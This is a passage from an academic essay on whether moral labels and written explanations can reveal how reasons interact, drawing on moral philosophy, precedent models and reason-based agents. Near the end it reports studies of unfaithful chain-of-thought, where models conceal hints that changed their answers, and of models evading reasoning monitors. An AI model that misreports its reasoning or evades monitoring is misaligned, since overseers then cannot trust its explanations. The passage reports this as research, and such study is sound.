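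That conclusion depends on treating an act as optional only if the reasons balance exactly. People may instead call an act optional unless the reasons against it are very strong. If every total from −5 to 0 counts as optional, structure 1 also makes paying optional in all four cases, so the verdicts are no longer evidence for a disabler. A third label therefore helps only as far as we know what people mean by it.

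The other option is to add a fourth feature. Suppose the man once did you a large favour, which is a reason of weight +2 to pay him. There are now 16 cases and 32 minimal pairs. The effect on structure 4 depends on whether the threat disables this reason too. The table gives the totals for the four cases with both a threat and a favour.

| Also present | Structure 1 (threat −4) | Structure 4, favour still counts | Structure 4, favour disabled | Fixed weights (threat −6) |
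|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −2 | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Promise | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Need | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Promise and need | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If the favour still counts under threat, structures 1 and 4 give different verdicts in the first three rows, so a label for any of these rows would rule out one of them. If the threat disables the favour as well, the two structures differ only in the last row. If paying is not required there, structure 1 is refuted as it stands, but an atomist can reply that the threat was heavier than we thought. If the threat has a weight of −6, fixed weights fit all 16 cases, even if the labels separate wrong acts from optional ones.

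An atomist can also explain the other result with fixed weights. Suppose a threat cancels the promise and the need, but you must still pay a man who threatened you if he once did you a favour. Weights of +4 for the favour and −3.5 for the threat produce these verdicts in all 16 cases without any disabler. To rule out these weights, we need evidence that the favour weighs no more than the promise. The threat would then have to weigh less than the favour but at least as much as the promise and the need together, and no fixed weight could do both.

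Labels for a different kind of choice might provide such evidence. If you can pay either the man you promised or the man who did you a favour, and both choices are permissible, the two reasons seem to weigh the same. But this choice involves no threat, so it bears on the original cases only if the reasons keep the same weights when there is one. A new feature separates the structures only if we assume something about how that feature behaves, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

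### Kagan's objection to contrast arguments

Moral philosophers used minimal pairs long before anyone trained a model on them. James Rachels compared two men, each of whom would inherit if his young cousin died. The first drowns his cousin in the bath. The second goes in planning to do the same, but sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man behaved just as badly as the first, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

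In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) calls such reasoning a contrast argument and points out that it moves from one pair of cases to a claim about all cases. This step requires assuming that if a factor makes a difference anywhere, it makes the same difference everywhere, other things being equal. Kagan traces this assumption to the view that each factor contributes separately and the moral status of the act is the sum of these contributions. On that view, one comparison between cases that differ only in a given factor is enough to measure it, but if factors can affect each other's contributions, the comparison measures only what the factor does in combination with the other factors in those cases.

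Self-defence is a plausible example. Pushing someone into a pit is normally much worse than failing to warn them about it. If the person is trying to kill you, it isn't clear that pushing them is even slightly worse. A philosopher who generalised from the attacker would conclude that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it never matters, while one who generalised from an innocent person would conclude that it always does.

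Kagan's point also applies to inferring a structure from a pair of labels. Comparing the case with nothing to the case with only a promise shows that a promise counts in favor of paying when it stands alone. A researcher who concludes that the promise still counts for something after a threat, though not enough, assumes that its contribution stays the same. Structure 1 includes that assumption and structures 3 and 4 are incompatible with it, so the researcher has already chosen structure 1 over the other two.

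Verdicts bring a further difficulty, because two acts can both be wrong without being equally bad. Rachels avoided this by comparing how bad his two acts were, since on the additive picture equally bad acts must contain equal contributions. When the label records only whether an act is wrong, adding a promise to a case with a threat leaves it unchanged even in structure 1, where promises always count. A contrast between such coarse verdicts can therefore mislead an atomist as well as a holist.

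Additivity is attractive because it explains why considerations seem to pull in different directions when we deliberate, and why contrasting cases seem so instructive. But there are also familiar counterexamples. G. E. Moore thought that the value of a whole could differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the examples of tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork that are far more useful together than either is alone.

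Schwarz's *Is value additive?* defends the additive view, but only for things that matter ultimately, such as being free from pain. This restriction makes the view more plausible, but harder to apply. If promises matter only because of something more basic, such as other people's trust, then the basic considerations could be additive even though a promise's contribution varies from case to case. An annotator who edits a sentence changes the promise, but has no list of the basic considerations. Defending a contrast argument by appeal to additivity would therefore require showing that the edited feature matters ultimately.

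### Graded verdicts and the scale they use

Verdicts would be more informative if they recorded how acceptable an act is. Structures 1 and 4 both make paying wrong in all four cases with a threat. In structure 1 a promise makes paying less wrong, but in structure 4 it makes no difference, since all four totals are −1.

All three structures agree on every verdict in the payment table, but even a label for the direction of the change would separate them. Someone could compare the case with only a threat to the case with a threat and a promise, and judge whether adding the promise makes paying more acceptable, less acceptable or neither. "More" fits structure 1, "neither" fits structure 4, and "less" fits the structure in which a threat turns a promise into a reason against paying.

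Rao and colleagues' labels come close to this, but they allow only "more" and "less". Their error analysis includes what they call trivial contexts, details that often matter morally but make no difference to the act in question, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". For their purpose such contexts are failures, and it is reasonable to filter them out. But a disabled reason would look exactly the same, so a dataset meant to reveal disablers should keep these cases and label them "no difference".

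Jin and colleagues have a different kind of graded data, the percentage of people who accept each exception. When they test models, they reduce each percentage to yes or no according to the majority. A small child making a big splash but little noise (32% acceptance) therefore gets the same label as breaking the neighbour's windows for 100 dollars (3%). A model could match every label and miss this difference. The percentages are also ambiguous, because 32% may mean that most people find the act slightly wrong or that a third find it perfectly fine.

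Graded verdicts have a subtler problem, which the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained in 1978 for memory experiments. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, and whether the data contain an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement.

Suppose structure 1 is correct and the share of people who say you must pay is the logistic (S-shaped) function of the total.

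| | No promise | Promise | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| Threat | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

In this example, the promise adds exactly 2 to the total with or without a threat. Its effect on the percentage seems about three quarters smaller when there is a threat, because the curve is flatter near 0% than in the middle. A researcher who compares the percentages might report that threats weaken promises. If the researcher converts each percentage p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the effect is 2 in both rows and the interaction disappears.

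The conversion can also create an interaction. If a promise raises agreement from 50% to 60% without a threat and from 5% to 15% with one, its effect is 10 points in both cases. In log-odds the effects are 0.4 and 1.2, so the promise looks three times as strong under threat. The percentages alone don't show which scale corresponds to the weight of reasons, so anyone who claims to have found a modifier in such data is also making a claim about how judgements turn into numbers.

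Some findings, such as a reversal or a complete lack of effect, hold under every change of scale that preserves the order of the answers. Lying makes a statement less acceptable in ordinary conversation and more acceptable in the bluffing game, and no such rescaling can make both effects point the same way. If structure 4 is right, the curve gives 27% agreement under threat both with and without the promise, and the two percentages remain equal after any rescaling. Graded verdicts are therefore better evidence of disablers and reversals than of modifiers, which only make a reason stronger or weaker.

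Even a lack of effect can be an artefact of the rating scale. An annotator who ticks "completely unacceptable" for every payment to someone who makes threats would give the same answer with and without a promise, although the promise might still count for something in her view. Researchers could check this by using a milder threat, so that the answers fall in the middle of the scale, but they would then be assuming that a mild threat works in the same way as a serious one.

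### Choosing the next case

Labels cost money, so it makes sense to request the ones that would narrow the choice most. A label is informative if the remaining candidate structures disagree about it. With yes-or-no labels, the best case is one where about half the candidates, weighted by plausibility, predict each answer. Each label can then halve the number of candidates, so ten labels could in principle identify one structure out of about a thousand.

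The four structures in the table with the favour show how much the choice of case matters. All four give the same verdict on 12 of the 16 cases, so labelling those cases would not narrow the choice. The best first choice is the case with all four features. If paying is required there, structure 1 and the version of structure 4 in which the favour still counts remain, and the case with only a threat and a favour decides between them. If paying is not required there, the remaining two are the version of structure 4 in which the threat disables everything and the fixed weights with a threat of −6. No further verdict on these 16 cases can separate those two, so the developer should stop collecting labels of this kind.

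In ClarifyDelphi, Pyatkin and colleagues reward questions whose possible answers lead to different verdicts. A question can meet this standard without helping to identify the structure of reasons behind the verdicts. In the payment example, if you have made a promise, "Did he threaten you?" is an excellent question by this standard, since you must pay if the answer is no and need not if it is yes. The answer would help someone decide whether to pay. But structures 1, 3 and 4 all predict these verdicts, so the verdicts would provide no evidence about which of the three is right.

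To study structures, researchers could reward disagreement between models instead of disagreement between answers. In this method, called query by committee, they train several models on the same labels and ask people about the cases on which the models differ most. The 100 versions of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues trained would make a good committee for their task, because they scored almost the same on the ordinary test but diverged on the sentences about professions. But models that share a design and pretraining may also share an inductive bias. If they all treat threats as outweighing promises, their disagreements will never reveal the alternative, so it would help to include some models built to have different structures.

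Choosing contrasting cases also requires human judgement at some point. Pyatkin and colleagues tried a version of their system, ClarifyDelphi, that wrote many questions and picked the one that divided Delphi's verdicts most. The answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi itself. Yet people could think of both a supporting and a reversing answer for only 35% of its questions, compared with 44% of ClarifyDelphi's. The cases that most divide a model's outputs may just be the ones where the model is erratic.

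## Whether explanations narrow the choice

A label is only a verdict, however carefully the developer chooses the next case. An annotator could also write down the reason, so that "wrong" becomes "wrong, because he threatened you". This seems to be exactly what verdicts leave out. Legal theory offers a precise way to measure how much the reason adds, because judges publish reasons with their decisions and later courts have to work out how far those reasons bind them.

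### Two models of precedent

A common law court generally has to follow an earlier decision, or precedent, unless it can point to something that makes the new case different. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) starts from the idea that a new decision must be consistent with how courts weighed the reasons in relevant earlier cases. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) compares this account, the reason model, with a simpler one, the result model.

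Both models describe a case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. The result model records the factors and the outcome. The reason model also records the court's reason, which consists of one or more factors that favoured the winning side.

Suppose you promised to pay a man who needs the money, but he threatened you and the debt had already been settled. The promise and the need favour paying, and the threat and the settled debt count against it. The annotator judges that you should not pay. In a new case, you again made a promise and the man threatened you, but he does not need the money and nobody has settled the debt.

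In the result model, the old verdict binds the new case only if the new case is at least as strong against paying as the old one. The new case must contain every factor against paying that the old case had, and no factor for paying that the old case lacked. The new case lacks the settled debt, so the result model permits either verdict.

In the reason model, whether the new case is settled depends on the reason the annotator wrote down. If her reason was the threat, her decision ranks the threat above the promise and the need combined, because both were present and the threat was enough to defeat them. Paying the man because of the promise would rank the promise above the threat and contradict the earlier ranking, so the model rules out paying. If her reason was the settled debt, or the threat and the settled debt together, the new case remains open.

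Four yes-or-no factors give 16 cases and therefore 65,536 possible verdict functions. Specifying which factors count for paying and which count against leaves only 168 of these functions, because adding a factor for paying can then never turn "pay" into "don't pay", and adding one against can never do the reverse. With two factors on each side, nine of the 16 cases contain a conflict, meaning at least one factor for paying and at least one against are present.

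| What the learner knows | Conflicts settled (of 9) | Verdict functions left |
|---|---|---|
| Polarities only | 0 | 168 |
| Polarities and the old verdict | 3 | 84 |
| The same, and the reason "threat and settled debt" | 3 | 84 |
| The same, and the reason "threat" | 6 | 20 |

In the last row, the threat settles every case in which it appears, so only the eight cases without a threat are open, and 20 functions of the other three factors respect the polarities. The explanation therefore cuts the number of functions from 84 to 20, about as much as two more well-chosen labels would. That is useful, but the assumption of fixed polarities narrowed the choice far more, before anyone had judged a case.

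Holists reject that assumption. Because of cases like the bluffing game, "is a lie" doesn't consistently favour either side, so it can't be a factor in either model. If polarity can vary without limit, the annotator's verdict still halves the number of possible functions, from 65,536 to 32,768. But the explanation "because he threatened you" then implies nothing about which side a threat favours in any other case.

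The reason model allows some of what holists want. It ranks sets of factors without adding up weights, so a threat could defeat a promise or a need alone but lose to the two together. But it assumes that an extra factor on one side never weakens that side. Heat and rain, each a reason not to run, break this rule because rain can make the heat easier to bear. If you once decided against a run because of the heat, the reason model requires the same decision on an equally hot day when it is also raining, provided nothing new favours running.

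### Whether a stated reason is complete

Even in the reason model, a later court can depart from a precedent by citing a factor that the earlier case lacked, which lawyers call distinguishing the precedent. Mullins imagines a court that let an airline refuse a passenger's crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. A later court can still rule for a passenger whose dog poses such a risk by citing the fact that the dog is an assistance animal, because the first court never had to consider that factor.

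Courts sometimes go further and reinterpret the precedent. In the payment example, a later judge might concede that the earlier decision mentioned only the threat, but claim that it rested on the threat and the settled debt together. The new case has no settled debt, so the precedent no longer applies. Mullins proves that if courts may do this to every precedent, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. Each decision then rests on all the factors that favoured its outcome, and the reasons the courts gave make no difference.

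He defends the reason model by treating this practice as a limited form of overruling. Distinguishing a precedent adds to the rankings that past decisions support, whereas reinterpreting one removes some of them. He also suggests that a court's wording may constrain later courts only informally.

An annotator's explanation may also be incomplete. She may have written "because he threatened you" because the threat was the most striking fact, even though she would have told you to pay if the debt had still been open. A learner that treats every explanation as if it might be incomplete still has 84 verdict functions to choose from. If it instead assumes that four in five explanations are complete, it can assign a probability of at least 80% to "don't pay" in the new case. That seems more reasonable, but it requires an estimate of how often people leave things out.

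Features that come in degrees, such as the seriousness of a threat or the size of a debt, cause a similar collapse. *Modifying the reason model* (2020) reports that an earlier extension of the reason model to such features unexpectedly turned it back into the result model, which supports inferences only to cases that are at least as strong. The paper proposes a modification that keeps the two models distinct.

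Counting the absence of a settled debt as a new factor in favour of paying might avoid reinterpretation, but Mullins gives two reasons for caution. First, in a trade secrets dispute, the fact that the defendant bribed an employee favours the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not favour the defendant. Second, a description that doesn't mention a fact may be incomplete, which is especially common in datasets like the Norm Bank, whose items are often only a few words long.

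### An agent that learns from reasons

In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues propose an artificial agent that learns from a verdict and a reason together. They start with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They then add a module that limits the agent to actions its moral reasons allow. The module uses another part of John Horty's work, a logic of default rules. Each rule links a fact to a type of action it favours, and a priority order determines which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

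Their example is a simple grid world with two shores and a narrow bridge between them. The agent has to deliver a package to the far shore as fast as possible. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push someone off the bridge by walking into them. It should learn to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. Sometimes a person on the bridge blocks the way to a person in the water, and the agent can't follow both rules.

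The agent starts with no rules and no priorities, and repeats four steps.

1. It reads off the morally relevant facts and finds the rules they trigger.
2. If no next action fits all of these rules, it uses its priorities to work out which sets of rules it could follow. If more than one set remains, it picks one at random.
3. It chooses an action that fits the selected rules.
4. If the action was wrong, a "moral judge" reports what the agent should have done and why. The agent adds the corresponding rule if it doesn't have it yet, and ranks it above every rule it had just followed.

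Suppose the agent knows both rules but has not ranked them, and happens to wait while someone drowns. The judge reports that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent already has this rule, so it only needs to rank rescuing above waiting. It will then attempt the rescue whenever the same conflict arises.

The judge's reason is as important as the correct act. If an agent without any rules learned only that it should have carried out a rescue, it could just as well conclude that a person's presence on the bridge was the reason to carry it out. It would then try to rescue people who were safely walking across. Giving the agent the judge's reason excludes this rule after a single case.

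The agent can still learn more than the judge meant to teach. Suppose it also has a rule about keeping quiet at night, and was both waiting and keeping quiet when it ignored the drowning person. The fourth step ranks rescuing above both rules, although nothing in the case suggested that rescuing people conflicts with keeping quiet.

The agent also can't learn priorities that vary with the context. Suppose the judge thinks rescuing normally comes first, but waiting comes first if the person on the bridge is a child. If the judge gives "someone is on the bridge" as the reason for waiting, the agent ends up ranking each rule above the other, which no priority order allows. The atomist's usual remedy is for the judge to cite "a child is on the bridge" as a separate reason, but then the judge has to know in advance how finely to describe a reason.

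Baum and colleagues assume consistent feedback and leave inconsistent feedback to future work. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, generalises the reason model to precedents that contradict each other and argues that the generalised model still behaves sensibly. A similar generalisation could help with explanations from crowdworkers who disagree. But the judge who makes an exception for children isn't inconsistent, and treating her feedback as a contradiction would obscure the exception's dependence on the child.

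The 2024 paper contains no experiments. For *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version of the agent and tested it in simulations of the bridge. The judge was a program with the two rules and their ranking written into it. Dargasz reports that the agent learned sound reasoning from the judge's feedback and acted on it, though the experiments also revealed limitations. The results show that the method can transfer a short list of rules from a judge to an agent that describes cases in the same terms, but not how well the method would work with explanations in people's own words.

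The agent works out its duties with rules but carries them out with separately trained neural networks, so it may correctly conclude that it ought to rescue someone and still take a poor route. The judge objects after seeing only the action, and can't tell whether the agent lacked the reason or acted on it badly. In that case the agent ignores the objection, because it already has the right rule and ranking.

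### Datasets with written reasons

People have already written many short moral explanations. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Forbes, Hwang and colleagues released in 2020, has 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". It supplied most of Delphi's training data. Crowdworkers labeled each rule on 12 dimensions, including how good or bad the act is, how much social pressure people would feel, and whether the act is probably legal.

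A rule of thumb resembles one of Baum and colleagues' default rules because it identifies a feature and which way it counts. But the dataset has no priority order among its rules of thumb. Someone who has to blend food for a sick relative at 5am has a reason to run the blender and a reason not to, and two rules of thumb could express these reasons without showing which is stronger. Moral Stories gets closer by pairing a norm with an action that follows it and one that breaks it. This shows which norm the writer had in mind, but not what would override it.

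The word "rude" also leaves out a step in the reasoning. The noise and the hour make the act rude, and its rudeness counts against it. Legal theorists call this kind of consideration an intermediate factor. Bench-Capon has argued that such factors play no role in how precedents constrain courts, but Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. A learner given the explanation "because it is rude" can tell what kind of objection the annotator had, but not which facts gave rise to it. It can't tell, for example, whether the act would still be rude if the neighbours were away.

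Some written reasons come from language models, such as the rationales that accompany the contexts in Rao and colleagues' collection. These rationales may be sensible, but they are evidence of what a model predicts people would say, which is at best indirect evidence of why people judge as they do.

### What "because" leaves open

An annotator could naturally write "You need not pay him, because he threatened you" whether they think the threat outweighs the promise (structure 1), disables it (structure 3), or disables it and also counts slightly against paying (structure 4). Explanations of this kind therefore can't separate the structures that the minimal pairs failed to separate.

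The reason model worsens the problem by recording every such explanation in the same way, with the threat as a factor against paying that ranks above the promise. This roughly matches structure 1, but in structure 3 the threat does not count against paying at all. Baum and colleagues' module has the same limitation, because one rule can defeat another only by having a higher priority and recommending something incompatible. Horty's fuller theory, in his 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, also has rules that exclude other rules from consideration, which would be a natural way to represent disablers.

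A format that keeps the roles apart is fairly easy to design. Alcaraz and colleagues store a reason with the action it bears on, its weight and its polarity, and represent disablers separately. An annotation form based on this scheme could include the question "Did your promise still count for something after he threatened you?" It could also include a question about whether you owe the man an apology for not paying, since owing one is more plausible if the promise was only outweighed.

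Better questions are easy to add, and they are a good reply to the complaint that "because" is vague. Getting reliable answers is harder. An annotator who would reach the same verdict whether or not the promise still counted may never have considered whether it did. If the form requires an answer, she will give one, but it may be a theory she has just made up about her own judgement.

### Whether people know their own reasons

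Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared people's verdicts with their justifications. They wrote pairs of scenarios to test three principles: that harming someone by acting is worse than harming them by failing to act, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. People's verdicts tended to follow all three. The researchers then asked participants who had judged two paired scenarios differently to justify the difference.

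For the principle about acting, 81% of the justifications were sufficient to explain the difference in verdicts, compared with 60% for physical contact and only 32% for harm as a means. A dataset of explanations would therefore reveal some of the features that affect people's verdicts much better than others. A learner that took the explanations as complete would often miss the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect, even though that distinction had affected the verdicts.

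Other experiments suggest that people can justify verdicts they never reached. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on the form. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. These arguments can't have been the grounds for their original ratings.

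The best-known and most disputed evidence comes from Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), who interviewed students about stories such as one in which adult siblings commit incest and, according to the story, nobody is harmed. Many students insisted the incest was wrong even after the interviewer rebutted each reason they gave, and some admitted they couldn't explain why. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. If it is common, many moral verdicts have no stated reason that a model could learn from.

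Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, object that many people don't believe the siblings' behaviour was harmless. These people have a good reason for their verdict, which the interviewer has wrongly ruled out. Others think that incest breaks a moral norm and is therefore wrong whatever its effects. After excluding people who accepted either kind of reason, the researchers found hardly any dumbfounding.

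McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) reply in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason when a researcher suggests it doesn't show that your verdict rests on it. They checked whether people also mentioned the reason unprompted and, in two of their studies, whether those people appealed to harm consistently in other situations. Few people met all of these conditions for harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. This standard of evidence seems right, and it applies equally to annotators. If ticking "because of the threat" on a list counts as giving a reason, the data will contain many reasons that played no part in the verdict.

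Explanations can still be useful. The justifications for the principle about acting were mostly adequate, so a developer could trust explanations more where experiments have shown them to be accurate. The developer could also check explanations with minimal pairs. If an annotator cites the threat, the developer can remove it from the case and ask her again. If her verdict stays the same, the threat was either not her reason or not her only one.

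A developer may also care more about the reasons a person would stand by than about what caused the person's verdict. In the experiment by Cushman and colleagues, people could often identify physical contact as the difference between two cases but were reluctant to accept that it mattered morally. A model trained only on their verdicts might learn to give weight to physical contact. Their explanations would give the developer a reason to correct this, even though those explanations would not reliably show how people had reached their verdicts.

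### Whether a model's explanations govern its verdicts

Suppose that annotators' explanations are accurate and complete, and a developer trains a model to output a verdict j and then an explanation e for a situation s. The loss for one item is

−log p(j, e | s) = −log p(j | s) − log p(e | s, j)

The first term on the right is the same loss as in training on verdicts alone. The second rewards the model for predicting the explanation given the verdict. A model could achieve a low total loss by storing the verdicts in one mechanism and learning in another what people write after them. Because both mechanisms share a network, learning to explain may change how the model reaches its verdicts, perhaps for the better, but the loss doesn't require any such change.

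Putting the explanation first changes the two terms to −log p(e | s) and −log p(j | s, e). The verdict can now depend on the explanation. But the model still receives the original description as input, so it can also predict the verdict from the description without using the explanation.

Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the written reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled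 off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The questions tested knowledge, not moral judgement, but a moral classifier could fail in the same way. If the man's name or accent changed the verdict and the model then wrote "because he threatened you", its explanation would look fine to anyone who read only that case.

Comparing explanations across cases can expose some of these failures. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. Some models answered yes both times or no both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These models are all well behind current ones, so the figures are good evidence that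 this failure can happen but weaker evidence of how often it happens now.

Written reasoning is harder to dismiss when a model can't solve the problem without it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had difficulty hiding what they were doing when a task was so hard that they had to work it out in writing. This is encouraging for long and complicated cases, but it helps less with most items in ETHICS or the Norm Bank, because a model can usually judge an act described in one sentence without writing anything down.

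A developer can test whether an explanation governs a verdict by removing the cited threat from the case and checking whether the verdict changes. The developer can also leave the case alone and edit the explanation before the model gives its verdict, for instance by replacing the threat with a reason to pay. If the verdict never changes after such edits, the explanation probably had no effect on it. Even if the verdict does change, the model may only be following whatever text comes just before its answer.

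The agent that Baum and colleagues designed largely avoids this problem, because its rules determine which actions it may choose. If it rescues someone under the rule about drowning, that rule did restrict its options. But the agent receives the relevant facts as a ready-made list. A system that started from a written description would need a network to extract those facts, and it could then apply the rule correctly to a fact that the network had got wrong.

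### Explanations and new cases

Even a sincere explanation that governs the verdict is a finite piece of text, and more than one rule can fit it. Suppose all 10,000 labels about promises to pay now read "required, because you promised". These labels still fit the capped rule, under which promises of more than 5,000 pounds bind you only if someone has threatened you. An annotator who followed that rule could have given the same explanation for every sum in the data. Kripke's sceptic can also ask what the annotator meant by "promised".

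Under the reason model, the explanations exclude the capped rule only if the list of factors already leaves out the cap. If the only factors are promises and threats, the earlier decisions require you to pay the 6,000 pounds you promised. But if "the sum is above 5,000 pounds" is a factor against paying, a court could distinguish all 10,000 earlier cases, because none of them contained that factor. A developer can't solve this by closing the list for good, because that would also exclude acceptable exceptions, such as the one for ruin.

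Explanations have one advantage over further labels, in that they can exclude every cap at once. A label for one sum always leaves higher caps open, but an annotator can write "because you promised, and the amount makes no difference". Her sentence excludes them all only if the learner already understands "the amount makes no difference" as she does.
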